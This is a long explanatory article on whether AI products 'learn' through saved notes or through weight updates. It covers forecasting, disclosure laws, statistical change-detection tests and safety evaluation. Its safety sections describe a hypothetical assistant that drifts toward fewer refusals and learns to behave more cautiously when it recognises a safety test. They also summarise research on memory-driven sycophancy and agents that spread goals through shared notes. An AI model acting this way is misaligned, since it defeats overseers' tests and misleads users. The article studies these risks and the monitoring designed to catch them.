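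where W means that the developer will ship online weight updates, and E is the evidence. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If W is true, the developer would probably use the slogan, say with a probability of 0.9. But companies also use it for saved notes, so the probability is still 0.6 if W is false. The forecast rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or 14%.

A technical account of a training loop, like the one Cursor published for its Composer model, is much stronger evidence. If W is true, the probability that the developer publishes such an account is perhaps 0.5, since it might well keep the loop secret. The probability falls to 0.01 if W is false, because developers would hardly ever describe a training loop they don't have.

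| Evidence | Probability if W is true | Probability if W is false | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| A technical account of a training loop | 0.5 | 0.01 | 85% |
| No technical account | 0.5 | 0.99 | 5% |
| The slogan and no technical account | 0.45 | 0.594 | 8% |

The last row assumes that the slogan and the account are independent once W is known. If a company uses the slogan but never explains it, the forecast should end up slightly lower than it started.

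The 85% forecast depends heavily on how rarely a developer without a loop would publish such an account. If one in 20 would, perhaps to describe a research prototype that never becomes a product, it falls to 53%.

Repetition can also mislead a forecaster. Five articles that repeat one slogan are barely more informative than the slogan itself, but a forecaster who started at a probability of 10% and multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each article would reach 46%. The websites that wrote about Grok's supposed "Rapid Learning Architecture" could have had this effect, since they all relied on a few posts on X.

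### Questions that depend on the definition

People already bet on continual learning, and some of the questions specify the mechanism. One example, on the play-money betting site Manifold, is *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks models by users' votes. To count, a top-ten model must have a publicly available version that stores new information in its weights. The rules explicitly exclude saved conversations, retrieval and long context windows.

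An early copy of this question on Manifold had three criteria and a probability of 38%. In January 2026, the question's creator learned that Google lets customers train an adapter for Gemini 2.5, and wondered whether a daily adapter trained on someone's recent chats would count. The creator then added two criteria, requiring that updates happen automatically during or after sessions and that each update build on the last. A later copy shows 57%, although stricter criteria should make a "yes" less likely. Both probabilities came from very few traders, apparently three and then 12, so the rise is weak evidence about the technology.

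Here is how some systems would probably fare under the new criteria:

| System | Would it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaming in ChatGPT or Claude's agents | No | It changes stored text |
| A new snapshot trained partly on users' chats | No | The company trains it separately, over months |
| A new adapter for each user every night, trained from scratch | No | It discards the previous night's learning |
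| CLaaS, the prototype that trains an adapter during use | No | It is a research system with a small model |
| Cursor's five-hour loop | Doubtful | Five hours may be too slow, and the model would need a top-ten ranking |

A companion question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25%. The deadline in its title is a year earlier than the one in its criteria, "before January 1, 2028", probably because the creator copied the criteria from the other question. Forecasters who read only the title would therefore be betting on a different deadline from those who read the criteria.

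Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes the possible answer "A significant advance in continual learning". Its creator defines this by behaviour. The model should remember facts or skills over a long period as a human does, without the glaring memory errors of the agents in AI Village, a public experiment with long-running AI agents. An agent that keeps good notes could meet this definition without any change to its weights. The same product could therefore justify a "yes" here and a "no" on the question about weights. One trader complained that it was unclear how well a model would have to do on a proposed benchmark to qualify.

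Benchmarks can have the same problem. AI Engineer's *Continual learning* points out that the first version of Continual Learning Bench tested saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that updates weights. A record score on it would be evidence of better note-keeping and should barely change a forecast about online training.

Experts can also read one definition in different ways. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of researchers, defined an effective continual learner as an agent that updates persistently during deployment, learns new capabilities efficiently and doesn't catastrophically forget old ones. Two comments objected that this seemed to require changing the weights and to exclude a model that writes skills for itself. Four of the six respondents to one question put the chance that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners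 above 50%. If some respondents were thinking of models that save notes and others of models that update their weights, they weren't all forecasting the same thing.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind said about 2026

Around the end of 2025, a commenter on an AI forum wrote that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both "vaguely announced" continual learning for 2026. The public statements behind this remark are weaker than an announcement.

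Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed, according to Transformer. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a "satisfying" solution in 2026 on the No Priors podcast, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Amodei was giving an opinion about a research problem and Douglas was making a prediction about the field, and neither promised a product. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei doubted that continual learning was necessary and suggested that doing without it might be one way to make AI safe.

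The evidence for Google DeepMind is thinner. In November 2025, Google researchers published Nested Learning, a design in which some of a model's weights update faster than others during use. According to Transformer, it attracted crowds at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. But the test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the work was enough to solve the problem. For *Google's rise, RL mania, and a party boat*, Sources asked people in the field what they would be discussing in 2026. Paige Bailey, Google DeepMind's developer lead, chose robotics and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

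Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Bouchard noticed that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning (2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). If so, a listener could easily mistake a new memory feature for the missing breakthrough.

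The products that followed mostly store text. In 2026 Anthropic released memory files and dreaming for agents, and Google gave Gemini access to more of its users' chats, emails and photos. Neither company has announced a product that updates a model's weights as people use it. The clearest example of such a product came from Cursor.

Whether Douglas was right therefore depends on the definition of continual learning. If it requires changed weights, the prediction has not come true, with less than four weeks of 2026 left. If notes count, a supporter could point to Harvey's reported gains from dreaming, though "satisfying" would still be subjective. Patel (2025) allowed for this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, predicting that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning might take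 another five to ten years.

### Predictions that need changing weights

A mistake about the mechanism can also lead to mistakes in other forecasts. In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated continual learning as a future development. Patel compares notes to a series of saxophone beginners who each read the previous player's advice before picking up the instrument for the first time, but no amount of advice would let the next one play well straight away.

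Several of the predictions assume that a company updates its model's weights using customers' work. A reader who thinks ChatGPT or Claude already does this every day might expect those predictions to have started coming true.

| Patel's prediction | Why weight updates would cause it | What private notes would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company pulls further ahead | More use makes the shared model better for everyone | Each customer's notes help only that customer |
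| Companies release their best models sooner | A model that stays internal misses months of learning from customers | Waiting costs much less |
| Customers find it hard to leave | What the model has learned stays with its provider | Customers can take at least some of their notes elsewhere |
| Regulators inspect companies monthly or quarterly | The model changes too often for a single check before release | The weights stay the same between releases, but the notes may need checks |

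Patel's example of an early release is Mythos, a model Anthropic used internally from February 2026 and released in June. If customer use had been improving the weights, that four-month wait would have given competitors an opportunity. Since customer use only adds to private notes, Anthropic lost some revenue and feedback by waiting, but an earlier release would not have made Mythos itself any better by June.

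Notes can still make it inconvenient to switch providers. A company might have thousands of files written for one provider's agents, and another model might work less well with them. But tools such as Google's memory import already make switching easier.

### Two mistakes about a safety evaluation

Suppose a company tests an assistant in March and finds that it usually challenges bad business plans. In June, staff complain that it has become too agreeable. The model's weights haven't changed, but the assistant has saved hundreds of notes about what each person likes and believes.

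If the safety team thinks the model has been learning by updating its weights, it will conclude that the March results are out of date and rerun the tests. It will probably send the questions directly to the model without notes, as it did in March. The results will be about the same, and the team may dismiss the complaints, missing the drift because it is in the memory store and not the weights. The March results are still accurate for the model without notes, but they never applied to the assistant with three months of notes. To investigate, the team should compare the same snapshot's answers with and without the notes.

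Now suppose the assistant has a training loop like Cursor's, but the team thinks it only keeps notes. The team believes the weights are fixed, so it trusts the March results. With a new checkpoint every five hours, the company could replace the model 67 times during a two-week evaluation, and the results could be out of date before the team finished writing them up. If a harmful habit appeared, the team might delete the chats that caused it and expect the habit to disappear. But the model would already have trained on those chats, so the company would have to restore an earlier checkpoint or train the habit out.

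The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could happen to CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from each user's reactions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them are harmless, so it gradually refuses less often. It might even learn to recognize the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. None of this requires anyone to attack CodeBot. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so later training can overwrite it.

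Running the tests continuously wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests too. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift before someone has to retest it, and logging what it learned. It also proposes checking whether the internal features responsible for refusals survive each update, though it says the tools for this don't exist yet. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, notes that many alignment methods also assume a single, static base model.

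Both mistakes are inferred from how these systems work, and no public incident report seems to describe a safety team making either one. The documented confusion mostly involves individuals, such as the interview participants who thought memory was a form of further training. In a secondhand story on a forum, a professor offered students extra credit for correcting ChatGPT whenever it failed to name the professor as the leading expert in the field. The professor apparently believed the students' corrections were teaching the model for all users.

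Memory has also interfered with at least one documented test, Willison's informal experiment on identifying where a photo was taken. A safety team that used an ordinary account could have the same problem.

### Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour

A model with fixed weights may still become less safe over time if a memory feature changes its context. A test with an empty memory measures the model's behaviour in only one context, and recent experiments on sycophancy suggest that behaviour can differ greatly between contexts.

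Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, took questions about science, medicine and everyday morality and invented a plausible misconception for each. One model played a user who held the misconception, and another played an assistant that discussed it with them. The researchers then gave a third model the original question under different conditions. It received no earlier chat, the whole chat, or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the chat. They measured

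sycophancy = P(y = y\* | y⁰ = ŷ)

where ŷ is the correct answer, y⁰ is the model's answer without the chat, y is its answer under the condition being tested, and y\* is the wrong answer that the misconception favours. The measure is therefore the share of originally correct answers that switch to the user's mistake. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
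|---|---|---|
| No earlier chat | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse on the moral questions with Mem0's notes from the chat (40.2%) than with the whole chat (1.6%). Bensal and colleagues think this happened mainly because the memory systems saved the user's beliefs and left out the assistant's objections. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the chat had supported the user (43.7%) or criticized them (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake.

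Notes also helped when the user was right. On moral questions that a model had got wrong, correct notes led it to the right answer at least 72% of the time. The chats were synthetic, and the memory systems are not the ones in ChatGPT or Claude, so the rates for those products could be quite different.

Real users' data produced a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a profile based on one participant's chats. The profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to avoid finding fault with the user, Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely, and GPT-4.1 Mini 16% more likely. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. But Llama became more agreeable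 when given the full chats, or even synthetic chats unrelated to the participant, so some of the effect may come simply from having a long context.

Personalization doesn't always make a model more submissive. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalization made the models more emotionally supportive, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the model's role.

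In those experiments, someone other than the tested model prepared the context, but Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let agents write their own notes. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The software then deletes the conversation but keeps any notes. In a new chat, someone asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item using Sentimental Archiving.

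Across 16 models and two agent programs, later answers relied on the user's claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a fact.

The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% probably overstates the effect of the notes. The agents chose what to save and may have been more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway. Changing a note is a better test. When Mao and colleagues edited the notes of agents that used MiniMax-M3, the failure rate fell from 36.3% to 30.3% in one program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. Editing the notes worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. A strong instruction not to save such claims worked better still, reducing failures to the level of runs with no saved note.

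The surrounding program also made a big difference to failure rates. GLM-5.1 failed 69.6% of the time in Hermes-Agent but 20.7% in OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 did much worse in OpenClaw than in Hermes-Agent. A safety test of either model in one program would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

The weights still matter, since GPT-5.5 failed 71% of the time in Hermes-Agent and the newer GPT-6 Sol failed 15% of the time. But even for the newer generations, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate. A team that wants to test this could start with the kinds of note that Pulipaka and colleagues identify as causing trouble in PersistBench: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can use, ignore or update a memory, or limit where it applies.

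### Testing where a system is heading

Since notes and weights can both change behaviour over time, a single test before release may not be enough for either. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing how a system develops as it gains experience. They distinguish three levels of continual learning: the first lasts for one session, the second uses an external store, and the third changes the system's parameters. ChatGPT's memory is at the second level and a live training loop is at the third. Ordinary new releases don't count as continual learning, because the company changes the system deliberately and the system doesn't adapt by itself.

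In their notation, a system's output after turn t of session s comes from the distribution

p(· | z_{s,t}, x)

where x is the request and z_{s,t} is everything inside the system that experience can change, such as notes or weights. A frozen system keeps the same z throughout. Because z is too complicated to evaluate directly, they describe the system by what it can do and what it tends to do, and track how these change.

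Their first tool is a sandbox in which the system goes through many sessions with scripted tasks, simulated users or attackers. At intervals, the testers switch off its learning and run the usual safety tests. For example, they might simulate 20 users for 50 sessions each and test after every tenth session, which would take 100 rounds of testing instead of one. The results would help train a monitor to predict how a real user's assistant will change, so the company could intervene before it became harmful.

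The mechanism determines what testers have to save. If only the notes change, testers can copy them after session 30 and branch several test runs from that point with the same model. They can also give the notes to the next model snapshot and see whether it handles them better. If the weights change, they need to save a checkpoint or adapter for each branch.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two reasons why sandbox tests might fail to predict a system's later behavior. A tiny difference in early experience could grow until prediction became impossible, as with the weather. A system could also settle into one of several stable patterns, some of which never appeared in the sandbox. For example, an agent might save a note that a user dislikes criticism, stop criticizing them, and treat the lack of complaints as proof that the note was right. Observing this once would prove that the pattern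 exists, but no number of good results could rule out other patterns.

They propose designs that make systems easier to predict, including limits on how much a system can learn before someone checks it and automatic pauses when a monitor's confidence drops. But they report no results from a full sandbox, and a company would have to pay for far more testing than it does now.

### The case for readable notes

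If a product has to learn from use, storing what it learns as text may be safer. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much worse when updates are hard to read and can take the system arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. A person or another model can read the text an agent has retained, and a filter can block a dangerous entry before it is saved. If an assistant starts to behave badly, the company can remove its notes and return to the tested snapshot.

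A note that looks harmless can still cause harm. "The user believes that it's fine to lie to a landlord" may be an accurate record, and someone checking the notes for errors would leave it alone. Bensal and colleagues' results suggest that such a record can change a model's answer if it omits the assistant's objection. Testers would also struggle to imitate months of real experience. They could invent many notes, but these might lack the chains of cause and effect that develop when an agent acts, sees the result and writes down what to do next.

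Because text is easy to copy, an agent could spread its goals by passing a file to other agents, whereas copying changed weights would usually require access to the model itself. Giving agents read-only access to shared stores limits this risk, but it also stops them from sharing useful discoveries.

Notes are a safeguard only if somebody reads them. Columbia Journalism Review reports a study in which chatbots created 96% of stored memories without an explicit request from the user. Most people are unlikely to check notes they never asked for, even though OpenAI's memory documentation includes the phrase "You're in control" five times. A company could have a second model review each new note, keep the assistant's objections alongside the user's claims, and require a person's approval before a note enters a store that many agents share.

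## How to identify the mechanism from outside

Customers, journalists and regulators usually can't look up whether a product's weights have changed, as the company's own engineers can. They have to infer the mechanism from documents, the product's behaviour and statistical tests.

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A slogan, or the assistant's answer to "Do you learn from me?" | Very little | Which mechanism the product uses |
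| Data-use terms | What the company may do with chats | Whether it does so |
| Help pages | What users can see, edit and delete | Processes that have no user controls |
| Version lists, release notes and system cards | When the company replaced a snapshot | Usually, whose data it trained on |
| Tests with memory on and off | Whether an effect depends on the memory feature | Whether the company also trains on the chats |
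| Statistical tests of an API, the interface developers use | Whether the model's output has changed | Why it changed |
| A technical account of the training process, checked by an auditor | What changes, from whose data and how often | How the system will behave later |

The order is rough because a statistical test is more rigorous than a few chats with memory on and off but answers a narrower question. The assistant's own answer is weak evidence because the model may have no information about the software around it and can confidently describe a feature that doesn't exist.

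### Reading the documents

Data-use terms often allow more than a company actually does. "We may use your content to improve our services" would cover both model training and an employee reading complaints. A promise not to train on chats is stronger evidence of what a company does, since breaking it could lead to legal action.

The most useful part of a help page is its description of the controls. If users can read, edit and delete individual items, the product probably stores text. If deleting someone's data requires retraining, as Microsoft warned customers of Copilot Tuning, the data has affected the weights.

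Version lists and release notes show when a company replaced a model, though the dates can be misleading. xAI's name for one version of Grok 4.20 contains a March date, while Google's cloud catalogue gives 14 April 2026 as the release date of xAI's reasoning model. The later date may only be when Google began to offer it.

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. The results apply to the model as tested, so Anthropic has proposed that developers update their cards when they substantially modify a model.

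### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

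These large developers set their own threshold for a substantial modification, but they have to explain it in a published framework. A developer that deployed a checkpoint every five hours would deploy about 1,750 a year. If it compared each checkpoint only with the one before, it might never find a substantial modification, even if December's model was very different from January's. The law doesn't require the report to include the source of the training data or how often the weights change. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, so it wouldn't normally cover a slogan such as "learns from you."

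New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same requirement to explain when a modified model needs new disclosures. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. But the Act doesn't cover companies that only host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Many products that advertise learning come from such companies.

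A separate California law is more useful for finding out where a company's training data came from. According to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), that law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before they release a system or a substantial modification to one. The documentation could reveal that the data included customers' chats, but it probably wouldn't identify the customers.

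The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's 2025 template for this summary, developers state whether they trained on users' prompts. A "yes" wouldn't show whether the model was trained continuously during use or between releases. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on that developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training an adapter for one customer would take far less, so the company generally wouldn't have to publish a summary for it.

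### Testing a product step by step

The tester first needs a habit that the assistant would almost never show by chance, such as calling the action points in a meeting summary "loose ends". The spelling of Katharyn's name would be a poor test in ChatGPT because OpenAI says ChatGPT may use the name on the account when "Reference chat history" is on. A correct spelling therefore wouldn't prove that ChatGPT had kept her correction.

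The steps below use ChatGPT's controls, but other products have similar ones.

1. Clear the custom instructions. Ask for a summary of the same meeting in 20 separate temporary chats, choosing "Unpersonalized" each time. "Loose ends" should almost never appear.
2. In three ordinary chats, correct the assistant's wording to "loose ends", without asking it to remember.
3. The next day, ask for the summary in 20 temporary chats with personalization on. Temporary chats don't create memories, so the test doesn't reinforce the habit.
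4. Repeat the request in 20 unpersonalized chats. Then turn Memory off in the settings and try again in ordinary chats. An unpersonalized chat also leaves out custom instructions and plugins, while the Memory switch is more specific.
5. Ask for the summary from a new account, using the same model.
6. If the product shows the saved note, change "loose ends" to "odd jobs" and ask again. Then delete the note, test, delete the old chats and test once more, allowing time for each deletion to take effect.
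7. Send the request to a dated version of the model through the API, first alone and then with the note pasted into the context.

The table shows whether "loose ends" should appear under each mechanism. The two rows about shared weights assume that many other users made the same correction, because one person's three corrections would have no visible effect.

| Mechanism | Memory on | Unpersonalized chat | New account | Notes and chats deleted | Dated API version, no note |
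|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instruction | Yes | No | No | Yes, until the user clears it | No |
| Saved note or profile | Yes | No | No | No, after a delay | No |
| Search of past chats | If the search finds it | No | No | No, after a delay | No |
| New snapshot for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the new version |
| Live training of shared weights | More often over time | More often over time | More often over time | More often over time | No, if the version is fixed |
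| Adapter for one user | Yes | Yes, unless the setting also unloads the adapter | No | Yes, until the company retrains or removes it | No |

Deleting only the note distinguishes the second row from the third, because a search can still find the old chats. An adapter is harder to tell from a note, since a company could unload it whenever the user turns memory off. Editing the note is the best test. If the assistant starts to write "odd jobs" in the next chat, it is using the note's text, because an adapter would need another training run.

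Pasting the note into the API request shows that text alone can produce the habit. This removes one reason to suspect a more complicated mechanism, though it doesn't prove that the product relies on text alone.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

Sampling is random, so one reply before and one after prove very little. Even if "loose ends" appears in none of 20 replies, its true rate could be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. Gradual changes in style need far more data. To tell a rate of 50% from one of 60%, with a difference of twice the standard error, the tester needs about

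n = 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 196

replies in each condition.

The company can also change hidden instructions or settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose the default system prompt, repetition penalties and temperature (which controls how random the replies are), usually without documenting their choices. ChatGPT can use some context for safety even with Memory off, so the test should be about something harmless.

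An app's behavior may also change because requests go to different models or machines. Anthropic had infrastructure bugs in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Caches, which store earlier results for reuse, can hide a change. If an app keeps an old copy of a user's profile, it may continue to behave the same way after the user deletes the note that caused the behavior.

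Testers can reduce these problems by alternating between memory-on and memory-off requests within the same hour, so that a software update should affect both conditions about equally. If they send all the memory-on requests on Monday and all the memory-off requests on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like an effect of memory.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Statistical tests can detect changes too small to notice in conversation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of replies, for example a reference sample from the API in January and another from the API in June. If nothing has changed, a January reply should resemble a June reply as much as it resembles another January reply.

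Their best test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates

D = S_JJ + S_KK − 2S_JK

where S_JJ is the average similarity between two January replies, S_KK between two June replies, and S_JK between one of each. Suppose two replies from the same month match in 12 of 50 positions on average, but a January reply and a June reply match in only nine. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model hadn't changed, D would be close to 0.

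To judge whether a D of 6 is too large to attribute to chance, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D. If 10 of 1,000 such splits give a D of at least 6, the p-value is about 0.01.

Gao and colleagues tested models with 25 prompts that asked them to continue Wikipedia passages in five languages. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting hidden watermarks or quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. A tester can therefore detect training without knowing what the company trained the model on.

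In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven produced output that differed from that of Meta's published weights. Outsiders don't have the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models, so they can only compare a service's output with its own earlier output or with that of another service offering the same model. They also can't use the rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025) on these models, because it needs a local copy of the reference model.

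### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

A reply shows which tokens the model produced but not how close it came to producing others. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records these numbers. After several requests at two different times, it calculates

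S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first sample and bᵢ is the average in the second. Random splits again show whether S is larger than chance would explain.

The tests used small changes to five open-weight models, some as slight as one step of fine-tuning. Each method's score was the chance that it would rate a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and Gao and colleagues' older test scored 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with the older test. However, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities.

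*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the token itself. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place. A model gives each possible token a score z, and the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. If two tokens have equal scores and no others are close, each appears about half the time. Suppose a tiny change in the weights raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap becomes 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, and the probability rises to 99.995%. A tester who had been getting both tokens would suddenly get only one.

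With five such prompts and three requests for each, this method scored 0.9 in a similar test. It scored 0.87 even when the model had been fine-tuned for only one step. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the meanings of the replies. In controlled tests, the monitor immediately detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

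*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that checks a model's identity through simple choices, such as picking a number at random, because different models tend to give different answers. The test asks five questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored reference. It was correct more than 99.5% of the time for the four models in the paper's cost analysis. Building a reference took 5,000 requests and cost $0.06 to $0.96, but testers can reuse it.

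This method can also estimate how often a service secretly uses a cheaper model. If the advertised model outputs 7 in 60% of replies, the cheaper one in 10%, and the service in 45%, then the cheaper model probably handles (60 − 45) / (60 − 10) = 30% of requests. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares the tools an agent chooses, which is useful when its actions matter more than its wording.

| Test | What it compares | Requests per check | Cost |
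|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Replies of up to 50 tokens | 250 | Under $1 per audit |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Log probabilities of one token | 10 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | One token | 15 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Leshin and colleagues | Replies of a few tokens | 800 | Not given |
| Miao and colleagues | Choices from a short list | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

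### Why a detected change doesn't reveal its cause

All these tests measure output, which depends on the weights, the context and the software that runs the model. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open-weight models, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 in November 2025 found a change, which could be mistaken for constant learning. The same model was completely stable on the service run by Moonshot, its developer, so DeepInfra's serving system is a more likely explanation than training.

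Miao and colleagues state that their test can't distinguish a different model from added retrieval, tools or other changes to the service. A new system prompt alone can trigger it for some models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to be more specific, which flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But 61% of the time it also flagged a change in how much the same model reasoned before answering, so a positive result still has several plausible causes.

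Documents can sometimes explain a change detected from outside. One of the eight changes reported in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* matched an entry in the hosting company Together AI's public changelog, which said that requests for one Mistral model now went to a different one.

Finding no change can be more informative than finding one. "Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs" monitored 19 OpenAI services for a combined 6.9 years and flagged nothing. If OpenAI had been retraining those models every few hours on users' chats, the tracking would probably have detected some of the changes. Still, the study set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and compared only neighbouring periods, so it could have missed a slow drift. ChatGPT may also have used different versions of the models from those tested.

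Even proof that the weights had changed wouldn't show that users' data caused the change. One possible test is for many volunteers to allow training on their chats, mention the same invented fact in them, and then ask later versions of the model about it from new accounts. If a later version reproduced the fact, and nobody had published it elsewhere, the company had almost certainly trained on the chats. If no version did, the result would mean little, because filters could easily have removed the fact or other training data could have outweighed it.

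### Why one user's adapter is harder to find

A monitoring service uses its own account, so it would never load an adapter trained for Katharyn. The test has to run from her account, usually through an app that doesn't show log probabilities or let the tester set the temperature. The app also adds notes to the context, which can change the output in the same way an adapter can.

One test is to copy all of a user's visible notes into a new account and compare how the two accounts behave. If they still behave differently, the original account might have an adapter, or the app might be using notes that it doesn't display. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details, so this test couldn't distinguish between these explanations for ChatGPT.

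Adapters can also make very small changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved a small model's weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of training with a LoRA adapter. After 256 steps, the difference was still 250-fold, and all the detection methods had trouble with adapters. The training was deliberately gentle, though. A company that wanted users to notice the personalization would probably train its adapters harder, which would make them easier to detect.

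### A verdict on an invented product

Suppose a small company sells Marlow, an assistant for office work that "learns how you work". Marlow runs on a dated model that the company rents from a large AI developer. Marlow's help page describes a list of "work habits" that users can edit. The terms allow the company to use content "to improve our services". The company publishes no transparency report because it hasn't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

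A tester follows the steps above, with these invented results:

| Condition | "Loose ends" in 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 0 |
| After corrections, memory on | 18 |
| After corrections, memory off | 0 |
| New account | 0 |
| Note edited to "odd jobs" | 1, with "odd jobs" in 17 |
| Note and old chats deleted | 0 |
| Dated API version without the note | 0 |
| Dated API version with the original note | 19 |

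The new account rules out a large change to everyone's model. The result with memory off fits either a note or an adapter that the setting unloads. Suppose the tester thinks at this point that a note is 90% likely and an adapter 10% likely. If Marlow uses a note, the immediate switch to "odd jobs" has a probability of perhaps 0.95, compared with 0.02 if it uses only an adapter. The probability of a note is then

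0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 99.8%

So Marlow almost certainly learned this habit by saving text. It could still have an adapter for something else, such as the user's writing style. To check, the tester could copy the notes to a new account and compare 200 emails from each account, but this would reliably reveal only fairly large differences.

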